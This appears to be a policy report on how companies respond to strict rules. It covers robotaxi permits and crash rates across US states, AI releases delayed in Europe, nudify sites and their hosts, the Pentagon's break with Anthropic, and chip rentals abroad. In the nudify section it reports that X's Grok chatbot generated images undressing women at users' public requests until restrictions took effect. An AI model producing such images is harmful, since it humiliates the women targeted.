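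Uber had earlier moved its testing to avoid one permit, but it later applied for another that it didn't need. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, after Pennsylvania had introduced a voluntary permit. Uber applied for it, put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on and drove no faster than 25 mph. All six companies testing in the state had applied, and officials told the NTSB that the companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. The death in Tempe probably did more than the permit to change Uber's habits.

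### Where driverless cars run now

California, Texas and Arizona still ask for different things before a company can run a car with nobody at the wheel:

| State | What a company needs | Who can operate |
|---|---|---|
| California | Separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and deployment, plus approval to carry paying passengers | Waymo, Zoox and Nuro can deploy driverless cars; AutoMo, Tensor and WeRide can test them |
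| Texas | An authorisation based mostly on the company's own statements | Waymo, Avride, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox have the main robotaxi fleets |
| Arizona | Under a 2018 order, a written statement that the cars meet basic conditions | Waymo has run a public service in Phoenix since 2020 |

The California entries come from the state DMV's lists for November 2026. California has also authorised Mercedes-Benz to deploy a system, but that system still needs a person in the driver's seat. A company with a permit may not be using it, but companies with test permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's roads in the most recent year with figures, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

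Texas tightened its rules on 28 May 2026, when it began requiring companies to have an authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, applicants must state, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a safe state if the system fails. The authorisation is free and never expires. The state can suspend or revoke it if a vehicle endangers the public, but must first give the company time to fix the problem, and is unlikely to act unless there is a risk of serious injury or death. The public can file complaints.

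No company left because of these terms, which is unsurprising given how small the burden was. The terms also produced the first official count of the fleets. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reports that Waymo had registered 577 vehicles and Tesla 42. Parameter, a technology news site, also reports 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Zoox.

Arizona has changed its rules less. In 2021 its legislature wrote much the same conditions into law but did not add the expert review of safety plans that the NTSB had recommended after Uber's crash.

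Most of these companies do not choose between strict and lax states. In February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 16 companies that had told the department how emergency crews should handle their vehicles. Ten also hold California test permits. Most of the other six make self-driving trucks, and California long barred heavy ones from its roads. That ban may well have helped concentrate driverless trucking in Texas, although Texas also has long, straight freight routes and good weather.

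California has kept a large share of the business. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with 54% in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, 40% in Phoenix and 6% in Austin. In August 2026 California let the company expand from 6 counties to 18, according to R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*. Zoox's cars have no steering wheel, so the company needed federal permission to charge for rides. It received that permission in July (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*), and by November California had also allowed it to deploy.

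The number of California permits for supervised testing has fallen from 62 in January 2019 to 26. Much of the industry disappeared over that period, so the decline doesn't by itself show that companies left for other states. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, two years later.

### Tesla stays out of California

Tesla comes closest to repeating Uber's choice. It has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025 and added cars with no steering wheel in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). In California it has only the permit for testing with a human in the driver's seat. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that the company recorded no autonomous test miles there in 2025, for the sixth year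 in a row, although Elon Musk kept saying a driverless service was months away.

Sierra Daily News reports that California's updated rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can deploy cars. The company must also submit a structured argument that the cars are safe. Tesla has recorded 562 miles since 2016, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. Its 42 Texas robotaxis could cover 50,000 miles in 12 days if each drove 100 miles a day. Tesla's reasons for not doing more testing in California aren't known outside the company, but it may be reluctant to report each time a human has to take over, or it may doubt that its system is ready for the state's review.

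Tesla does apply for some permits. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved its application to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area, five times as many as it allowed Waymo. Tesla also hasn't moved a driverless service out of California, because it never had one there. It launched in Texas first and postponed launching in California.

### What the crash reports show

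If the riskiest operators gathered in lax states, driverless cars there should crash more often per mile. Companies must report crashes to federal regulators, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, examined the reports for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 159 crashes on public roads that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, Cruise's in 50 and Zoox's in 10. These counts don't show which company was safest, because Waymo's cars drove much further than Zoox's.

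Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate for that company alone. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. Human drivers in the same places had about 4.1 per million. The gap varied by city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
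| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin figure means very little. Collision Repair Mag reports that it is based on about 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had two or three crashes at the average rate for the four cities. If Waymo had had one fewer crash, its rate would have been at least 30% below the human rate instead of 4% above it.

Waymo had its best safety record in Phoenix, under some of the country's lightest rules. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) likewise reports that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest there. A state with lax rules can therefore host a very safe operator, although Arizona also hosted Uber. These results don't show that light rules make cars safer, because Waymo runs similar cars in each city and San Francisco has denser traffic and steeper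 streets.

Tesla's record is harder to judge, partly because the company doesn't publish its robotaxis' mileage. Parameter counts 17 incidents involving its Austin robotaxis in federal reports from July 2025 to April 2026. That is 34 incidents per million miles if the cars drove 500,000 miles, and 3.4 if they drove 5 million. Neither rate can be compared with the human rate of 4.1, because federal reports include many scrapes that no driver would report to the police. The IIHS kept only 22% of the incidents it reviewed. A blogger, Motorhead (2026), argues from federal data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its miles. That would mean Tesla's record was getting worse, but it wouldn't show that Tesla's record was worse than Zoox's. Zoox operates in California and doesn't publish its mileage either.

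Nobody can therefore tell whether the weaker operators are in the states with laxer rules. California and Texas could settle this by requiring every company to publish its driverless miles by city. This would cost the companies almost nothing because their cars already record the mileage.

### Products held back from Europe

Most AI products don't need a test track or a fleet, so a company that dislikes a government's rules can stay where it is and withhold the product from that market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, measured how often this happens across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

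Those percentages amount to 68 cases across the two markets. The study tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Regulation therefore held back about 7% of the 750 launches there would have been if the companies had released every model in both markets at the same time as in the United States.

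Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Britain's law is much like the EU's, but the EU enforced its version more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The Act could hardly have caused delays yet, because its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and authorities could not enforce them until a year later, after the study's data end.

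Meta withheld or delayed about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any of the other three companies. Delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies held back a publicly released model from either market. This decline may have happened because the companies built better compliance teams or because regulators made the rules clearer.

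A delay to a consumer product does not necessarily affect deployers. Europeans had to wait 71 days to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, on the company's website, but European developers could build it into their own products from the same day as Americans. By contrast, Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images barred companies based in the EU from using those models, but let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built with them. That gave European start-ups a reason to set up abroad, even though Meta itself had not moved.

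The study relies on public sources to explain each delay, and a company that wants looser rules, or whose product isn't ready, has a reason to blame regulators. It counts a minor update the same as a flagship model. It covers only four large American developers, so it doesn't show what small deployers did. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the models are. Rules on personal data most burden a company such as Meta that wants to train on its users' posts, but training on those posts has little to do with whether the model could help someone commit fraud.

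Unlike relocating a product, withholding it from Europe need not increase its use elsewhere. Americans use the product as they would have anyway, while Europeans go without it or find a substitute. By the break-even rule, if the substitutes were twice as harmful as the product, harm in Europe would rise only if more than half of the Europeans who would have used the product switched to them.

The study suggests that American national security policy may now hinder Europeans more than European regulation does. US export controls led Anthropic to pull two of its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, in 2026. An order from a company's own government is harder to avoid than a foreign market's rules, which the company can escape by not entering that market.

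### State laws on advanced AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. No large developer is known to have moved or withdrawn a model because of either law.

The companies had little reason to relocate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published the kind of safety frameworks that the laws later required. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for those companies a fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Moving an office would also do little to avoid New York's law, which covers models that a company developed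 elsewhere but offers in the state.

A stricter law might have produced a different result. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill with stronger safety duties, could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. Musk also announced that year that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters from California to Texas, but he blamed a law about gender identity in schools.

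### Companies that carry on regardless

Some companies don't comply with a government's rules and have no local operations to withdraw. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet and sells access to police forces. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it for including their countries' residents. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

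When Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 what it did with Italians' personal data, DeepSeek similarly replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

These cases fit the view that some of the riskiest deployers were never overseen by strict jurisdictions. Europe's fines did not make Clearview relocate. They also had less force than California's action against Uber, because a Dutch regulator cannot seize a database in the United States the way the California DMV could take Uber's cars off the road.

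### Countries that court AI companies

Several governments advertise light rules as a reason to invest. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines, and the government says it wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country. Argentina offers tax breaks for large investments, and a 2026 proposal there would use light AI rules to attract companies.

So far, such offers have attracted more plans for infrastructure than risky uses of AI. In October 2025, before the Argentine proposal, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with the energy company Sur Energy for a large data centre project in Argentina. Tax breaks, land and cheap power could explain that interest even if AI rules played no part. The EU's AI Act would still apply to a company running a model in Argentina if people in the EU used the output.

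OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in Tokyo, but also in London, Paris and Munich, which suggests they go where their customers are. There is no well-documented case of a company moving a high-risk use of AI to Japan or Argentina to escape stricter rules at home. This absence is stronger evidence about large developers, whose moves make the news, than about small deployers, because a ten-person firm could reincorporate elsewhere without anyone noticing.

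The cases so far include four kinds of response, and Uber alone tried three of them in two years:

| Response | Examples | What happened to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Waymo and Zoox in California; Uber in Pennsylvania after the crash | The strict authority kept its view of the activity and its power to stop it |
| Withhold | Meta's delayed models in the EU; Tesla's driverless service in California | The authority kept the product out of its territory but had no say over its use elsewhere |
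| Relocate | Uber's 16 cars, from California to Arizona | The activity continued in a state that did not review it |
| Ignore | Uber's first week in San Francisco; Clearview AI in Europe | California ended the activity by revoking registrations; European fines did not stop Clearview |

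## What happens when cloud hosts and AI model providers refuse customers

A cloud host or model provider can drop a customer by enforcing its own terms, without a new law. Outsiders rarely see where refused customers go. Three cases give some evidence: websites that make fake nude images, the American military's dispute with Anthropic, and Chinese companies that rent AI chips they are not allowed to buy.

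### Sites that make fake nude images

"Nudify" sites use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a real person, usually a woman, into a fake nude. In 2025, Santiago Lakatos and a co-author reviewed 85 of these sites for the online publication Indicator. Amazon or Cloudflare apparently provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. If respectable suppliers were turning such sites away, most of them would probably be on obscure hosts in countries with lax rules.

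A larger survey found much the same a year later. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 sites, which together averaged about 40 million visitors a month. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attacks, served 104 of them, or about 58%. Another American company, Vercel, served 28. The institute found no sign that either company knew what these customers were doing.

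Cloudflare says that about a fifth of all websites use its network. If so, nudify sites are nearly three times as common among its customers as among websites in general. Busy websites of all kinds want protection from attacks, so this doesn't show that nudify sites chose Cloudflare because it was lax. A fairer comparison would be with other sites that have similar traffic.

These sites did not need to go somewhere with lax rules, because large companies had strict rules but were not enforcing them. Amazon's cloud terms forbid customers to violate other people's rights. YouTube and X restrict links to harmful sites, yet between December 2025 and February 2026 YouTube sent 1.8 million visits to the ten busiest nudify sites, and X sent 1.3 million. Governments have been little better at enforcement. British law has required pornographic sites to check visitors' ages since July 2025, but only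 2 of the 163 nudify sites accessible in Britain did so.

This evidence fits none of the three views well. Tighter terms did not drive these sites to lax suppliers, and two companies could have interrupted nearly three-quarters of the sites in the institute's survey.

It is less clear what would happen if the hosts did refuse them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue expects that operators could move to other hosts quickly, so it recommends that hosts act together. That is a prediction, since neither study followed sites that a host had cut off. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a 2024 Wired report that the messaging service Telegram removed nudify bots after journalists pointed them out, and that new ones soon appeared on the same service.

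Lakatos calls the industry resilient, and the institute thinks it has grown since 2023, when the research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month across 34 providers. The institute found 1.7 times as many visitors as Graphika, but it looked at more than five times as many sites, so the increase could come partly from the wider search.

App stores have gone further than hosts. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos. People had downloaded them 705 million times. Both stores deleted most of them. In March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find plenty of others by searching for the usual terms, but in June the same searches found none. Those searches would miss photo-editing apps that are sold for other purposes but can be misused to undress people. Nobody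 has shown whether former app users went to websites instead, and the institute's traffic figures stop in March.

When a single popular supplier starts to refuse, requests to it can fall sharply, as happened with Grok, a chatbot built into X. Around the end of 2025, users began replying to women's photos with public requests for Grok to undress them. Access was limited to paying users on 9 January 2026, and further safeguards followed on 14 January. The institute counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the start of April. Only about 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

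The restrictions probably explain only part of that fall. Most of the requests came between the end of December and 11 January, when the story was widely covered, and some people would have lost interest anyway. The posts also can't show where people went. Even if each of the roughly 380,000 requests before February came from a different person, and all of them switched to nudify sites, those sites' monthly visitors would have risen by about 1%, too little to notice in the traffic figures.

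The restrictions on Grok might have reduced the total harm to women even if every user who was refused moved to another website. Grok posted its images publicly, under the woman's own photo, and the institute found that users often meant to humiliate her. An image made on a website reaches her and her followers only if someone posts it, so each displaced request may have done less harm than it would have on Grok.

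A better test may be under way in Britain, which in April 2026 made it a crime to supply nudification tools. Large hosts now have a stronger reason to refuse sites that offer them, and researchers have a record of where those sites were hosted before the law. The law will do little about people who run open-weight image models on their own computers.

### The American military and Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon, a very large customer, rejected the company's terms and went elsewhere. This example doesn't depend on the military's uses of AI being the riskiest.

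The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year military contract worth up to $200 million. Its military terms were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

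Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon maintained that the military must be free to use its tools for any lawful purpose, and that no supplier should have a veto over its operations. At a meeting in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns understandable but told the company that the department "had many other vendors to choose from".

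On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. On 1 May, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the Pentagon made agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle to use their technology on classified networks. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) describes the terms as "any lawful use". Some of these companies supply computing infrastructure, but at least four were to supply models.

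It is hard to say whether the new suppliers are laxer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says its models can't be used under the deal to power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says it controls its safety software, provides the models only through the cloud, and has security-cleared staff involved. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the surveillance claim is misleading at best.

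Anthropic's prohibitions had also been weak because the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If OpenAI's description of its deal is accurate, the military may have moved to a supplier that can see more of how it uses AI. Outsiders would need the full contracts to judge whether it has.

The military moved nearly all its Claude work elsewhere, but most of it was work Anthropic was willing to support, such as research and intelligence analysis. Anthropic had excluded only two uses. There is no public evidence that the military has since used another company's model for either one, so the displacement rate for those uses is unknown.

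The US government's move off Claude shows how much the difficulty of switching can vary within a single customer. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, until about 1 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work. It finished more than a month late, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). A Korean report based on BBC coverage, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes the delay to Claude being embedded in several military systems, including a data platform run by Palantir.

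Switching off a model is also easier than replacing it. The agencies that dropped Claude in days may have gone without a replacement for a while. Parts of the government did not want to give up Anthropic's best technology. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

A customer whose requests are refused can sometimes resolve the problem with the provider instead of leaving. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was rejecting some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A model provider that can distinguish public health laboratories from people planning to poison others can loosen its terms for the laboratories alone.

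Anthropic's strictness may have cost it far more than the military contract itself. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the company's annualised revenue in May 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the supply-chain label has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other providers may be slower to refuse a large customer that can also scare off smaller ones. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every military contract for AI services, so the Pentagon was pressing all its AI suppliers to accept the terms that Anthropic rejected.

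American courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but that the wider bans were "illegal and baseless". Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under a different law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation.

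The September ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, while the August one blocked the bans on other agencies and on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

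### Renting chips that companies can't buy

The Pentagon had several approved suppliers at home. Chinese companies that want the best American AI chips have fewer options, because US export controls mostly prevent them from buying the chips but not from renting them in other countries.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes know-your-customer checks on the largest users of computing power. The government would set a threshold of computing power and revise it as technology changed. Cloud hosts would check customers above the threshold, keep records, and report customers that looked high-risk. The government would also hire people able to run and enforce the scheme and persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

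Egan and Heim see an advantage in controls on cloud access over controls on chip sales. A host can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a company has little control over a chip after selling it.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule. American cloud companies would have had to collect the names, addresses and payment details of their foreign customers, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. If the fifteen-person firm from the first section were European and used an American host, it would have had to identify itself under this rule, but not under Egan and Heim's scheme. Most nudify sites would also fall below that scheme's threshold.

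The department had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the order on which the AI training requirements were based. The identity checks are based on an older order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the government could still revive them.

Reporters found many examples of Chinese organisations renting restricted chips. In 2024 Reuters found public tender documents showing that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology through the cloud. One of them, Shenzhen University, spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account to use two kinds of Nvidia chip that it could not have bought. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Shanghai start-up that had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data centre. These arrangements were generally legal.

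The timing of some rentals suggests that tighter controls caused them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Its sources said this training had increased steadily since April, when the United States restricted sales of a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the bans.

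These examples are not enough to calculate a displacement rate, which would also require an estimate of how much computing power the controls denied to Chinese companies. The examples also provide little evidence about the riskiest users, because the controls exclude companies for being Chinese, regardless of what they do with the chips.

A company that rents chips abroad is still partly under American control, because the chips come from an American supplier and the United States can attach conditions when it licenses their export. A Chinese company that rents could suddenly lose access, while one that owns its chips can keep using them whatever the US government decides. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of chips. If it became law, it would cut off customers that the present rules don't restrict, and where they went next would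 show how many other suppliers would accept them.

### How easily each customer could leave

The cases differ in how many other suppliers were available, how much worse those suppliers were, and how much it cost to switch:

| Customer | Alternative suppliers | Quality gap | Cost of switching | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify sites | Many other hosts | Small | Apparently low | Large hosts mostly did not refuse them |
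| People refused by Grok | At least 181 websites | Probably small | A few minutes and about a dollar an image | Requests on X fell; where people went is unknown |
| US military | At least four companies with models | Small enough for most work | About seven months for the most deeply embedded uses | Moved almost everything |
| Chinese companies | Data centres in several countries | None, if the chips are the same | Moving data and sometimes staff abroad | Some rented; the share is unknown |

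The difficulty of switching providers delayed the military but did not stop it, because the Pentagon has plenty of money and its leaders had publicly committed to leaving. A small firm facing seven months of work would be more likely to accept its provider's terms. The quality gap between models may matter more than the difficulty of switching for customers of every size, because switching is a one-time effort, while a weaker model is a disadvantage for as long as the customer uses it.

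The number of alternatives can also mislead, because one provider's refusal can change how many others would accept the customer. Nudify sites have many possible hosts today, but if the largest ones began to refuse them, smaller hosts might follow to avoid bad publicity. With the Pentagon, rivals had the opposite incentive, because accepting its terms could win them a valuable customer. Refusals therefore seem likely to spread when a customer is embarrassing to serve, but unlikely to last when rivals want its business.

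### What hosts and providers could publish

Cloud hosts know which customers they have cut off, so they could measure displacement better than anyone else. Displacement is easiest to measure for websites because researchers can check whether a site is still running and estimate its traffic.

Suppose a host closes the accounts of 100 nudify sites that together had 10 million visits a month. Three months later, 60 of them are running at other hosts and get 3 million visits a month in total. Rival sites that never closed have gained 2 million monthly visits from people who used to visit the 100. The displacement rate is 60% if researchers count sites. If they count visits, it is 30% for the reopened sites alone and 50% with the rivals included. Visits are the better measure because a reopened site that nobody uses does no harm.

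Some visits would have stopped even without the closures. To estimate how many, a host could close the sites in two randomly chosen batches and use the second as a comparison group. If visits to the second batch fell by 10% before the host closed it, the first batch would have had only 9 million visits without the closures, and the true displacement rate would be 5 million out of 9 million, or about 56%. Waiting to close the second batch would let those sites run a little longer, so hosts should do this only if they cannot close every site at once.

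The host could give researchers the names of the sites in confidence and publish only the totals, since publishing the names would advertise the sites. It should count customers as well as sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, so a hundred closures might affect far fewer than a hundred people.

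Model providers have a harder task because they can't see what a former customer does with a rival's model. They could still publish how many accounts they close, why, and how many of those customers they catch trying to return. Two providers could also compare records to count the customers that one banned and the other then accepted. In disputes like the Pentagon's, publishing the contract terms would let outsiders compare what each supplier forbids and how it enforces those rules.

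Cloud hosts could report how many chip-hours they rent each month to customers from each country, based on where the parent company has its headquarters. Researchers could then see whether, and by how much, rentals in Malaysia or Indonesia rose after the United States tightened its rules. A country's total would reveal little about any one customer if several companies from that country rented from the same host.

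## Designs that kept insurance pools from unravelling

A cloud host that refuses a customer can usually no longer monitor it. Insurance markets can keep track of their riskiest customers, and governments and industries have arranged this in several ways. Some require everyone to buy cover, or divide the customers that no insurer wants among the insurers. Others make the members of an industry pay for one another's accidents, or require proof of funds before a firm starts work.

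### Making everyone buy

Massachusetts had guaranteed issue and community rating for individual health insurance from 1996, much like New York and New Jersey, although its prices could vary with age. A reform signed in 2006 also required most residents to have insurance from July 2007. Those who went without it paid a tax penalty of up to half the price of the cheapest plan on the state's new insurance exchange.

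Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, compared the state's individual market with those of other states. Hackmann and colleagues' 2013 draft gives detailed figures for people earning more than three times the poverty line:

| | Before the reform | Change due to the reform | Implied level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share insured | 70.3% | +19.4 points | 89.7% |
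| Average premium per year | $5,871 | −$1,143 | $4,728 |
| Average claims per year | $5,271 | −$621 | $4,649 |
| Insurers' markup | $601 | −$522 | $79 |

Average claims fell because the people who joined were healthier. If existing members' claims stayed the same, the newcomers must have cost about $2,400 a year each, less than half as much as existing members. This is the reverse of unravelling, and it suggests that the pool had lost many of its safest customers before the reform.

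Premiums fell by almost twice as much as claims because insurers also cut their markups. The draft estimates that premiums would have fallen by only $438 if markups had stayed the same. The new exchange made plans easier to compare, and a 2007 rule change required insurers to use the same pricing method for individuals and small employers. A mandate for AI firms would probably lower premiums by less without similar changes. The published paper put the gain to society from reduced adverse selection at $51.1 million a year, down from $71 million in the draft.

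The United States introduced a national mandate in 2014. Brookings (2018) found that, among people who earned too much to receive subsidies, the uninsured share had fallen by 24% in one survey and 39% in another by 2016. Only about 5% of this group had been uninsured, so the mandate could add few people to the pool, and the fall was 1.2 to 2 percentage points.

Even when everyone must buy insurance, insurers can compete to avoid risky clients. Suppose two insurers have 100 clients each, with expected claims of $4,000 per client at the first and $8,000 at the second, but the law makes both charge the same price. Each insurer would profit by attracting the other's safer clients and putting off its own risky ones. A regulator can remove that incentive by making the first insurer pay the second $2,000 per client, which leaves both with an average cost of $6,000.

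Massachusetts had arrangements for sharing risk among insurers, but the Society of Actuaries (2016) found that they played only a minor role in stabilising the market. The figures above are therefore evidence for the mandate but provide little evidence about transfers between insurers.

Transfers also suit AI insurance less well than health insurance. They let sick people pay the same as healthy ones, which many voters want because people mostly don't choose to be ill. A reckless AI firm that paid the same as a careful one would have less reason to improve. If regulators let insurers charge AI firms according to risk, there would be less need for transfers, but insurers would need to be able to measure that risk.

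### Sharing out the customers nobody wants

According to CSIS, Massachusetts became the first state to require car liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Drivers whom insurers refused could then not drive legally. Most states responded with assigned-risk plans, which divide rejected drivers among insurers in proportion to the business each does in the state. Each insurer bears the losses on the drivers it is assigned, and those drivers usually pay more than ordinary customers.

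In 1983 New Jersey passed a law replacing its plan with a joint association that charged roughly the same prices as ordinary insurers. Insurance companies earned fees for running the association's policies but did not bear the losses. The state also held down premiums in the ordinary market, so an insurer could gain by sending the association any driver it expected to lose money on. By the late 1980s the association covered about half the state's drivers. It had debts of more than $3 billion when the state abolished it in 1990.

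A pool that charges too little can attract safe customers as well as risky ones if the safe customers have to pay for its losses. Suppose a state has 80 safe drivers with expected claims of $800 each and 20 risky ones with expected claims of $2,000. The risky drivers join a shared pool, and the state covers its losses with a levy on everyone outside it:

| | Pool charges $1,000 | Pool charges $1,600 |
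|---|---|---|
| Pool's loss on the 20 risky drivers | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Levy on each safe driver | $250 | $100 |
| Total a safe driver pays outside the pool | $1,050 | $900 |
| Where safe drivers buy cover | The pool | Ordinary insurers |

At the lower price, safe drivers save $50 by joining the pool. Once they all join, the pool collects $100,000 but has expected payouts of $104,000, and nobody is left outside to cover the difference. At the higher price, the pool still loses money, but only the risky drivers use it.

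Florida had a similar problem with home insurance. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, Citizens, the state's insurer of last resort, offered subsidised premiums in high-risk areas, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*. Citizens undercut private insurers and became the state's largest provider of wind cover for homes.

A shared pool could help AI firms that insurers refuse only because their products are unfamiliar, possibly including the fifteen-person firm from the first section. The pool would need to charge more than ordinary insurers, and any insurer that sent it a client should bear part of the losses, so that insurers did not send it every doubtful case. The pool should also be free to refuse firms that fail a safety test. A government has no reason to guarantee cover to every company that wants to sell an AI agent comparable to the need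 for car insurance in New Jersey, where many people could not get to work without a car.

### Paying for one another's accidents

A nuclear accident could cost more than any single insurer or power company could pay. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each operator of an American nuclear plant must buy the most private liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. The federal government originally promised to pay for damage above that level, up to a limit, but in 1975 Congress began to shift this cost to the industry. If an accident costs more than the private insurance will pay, every operator must now contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which would raise up to about $15 billion from the roughly 95 reactors.

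This pool cannot unravel in the usual way, because an operator that leaves loses its right to run a reactor. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but operators have never had to make the additional contributions, so nobody knows how smoothly the government could collect them.

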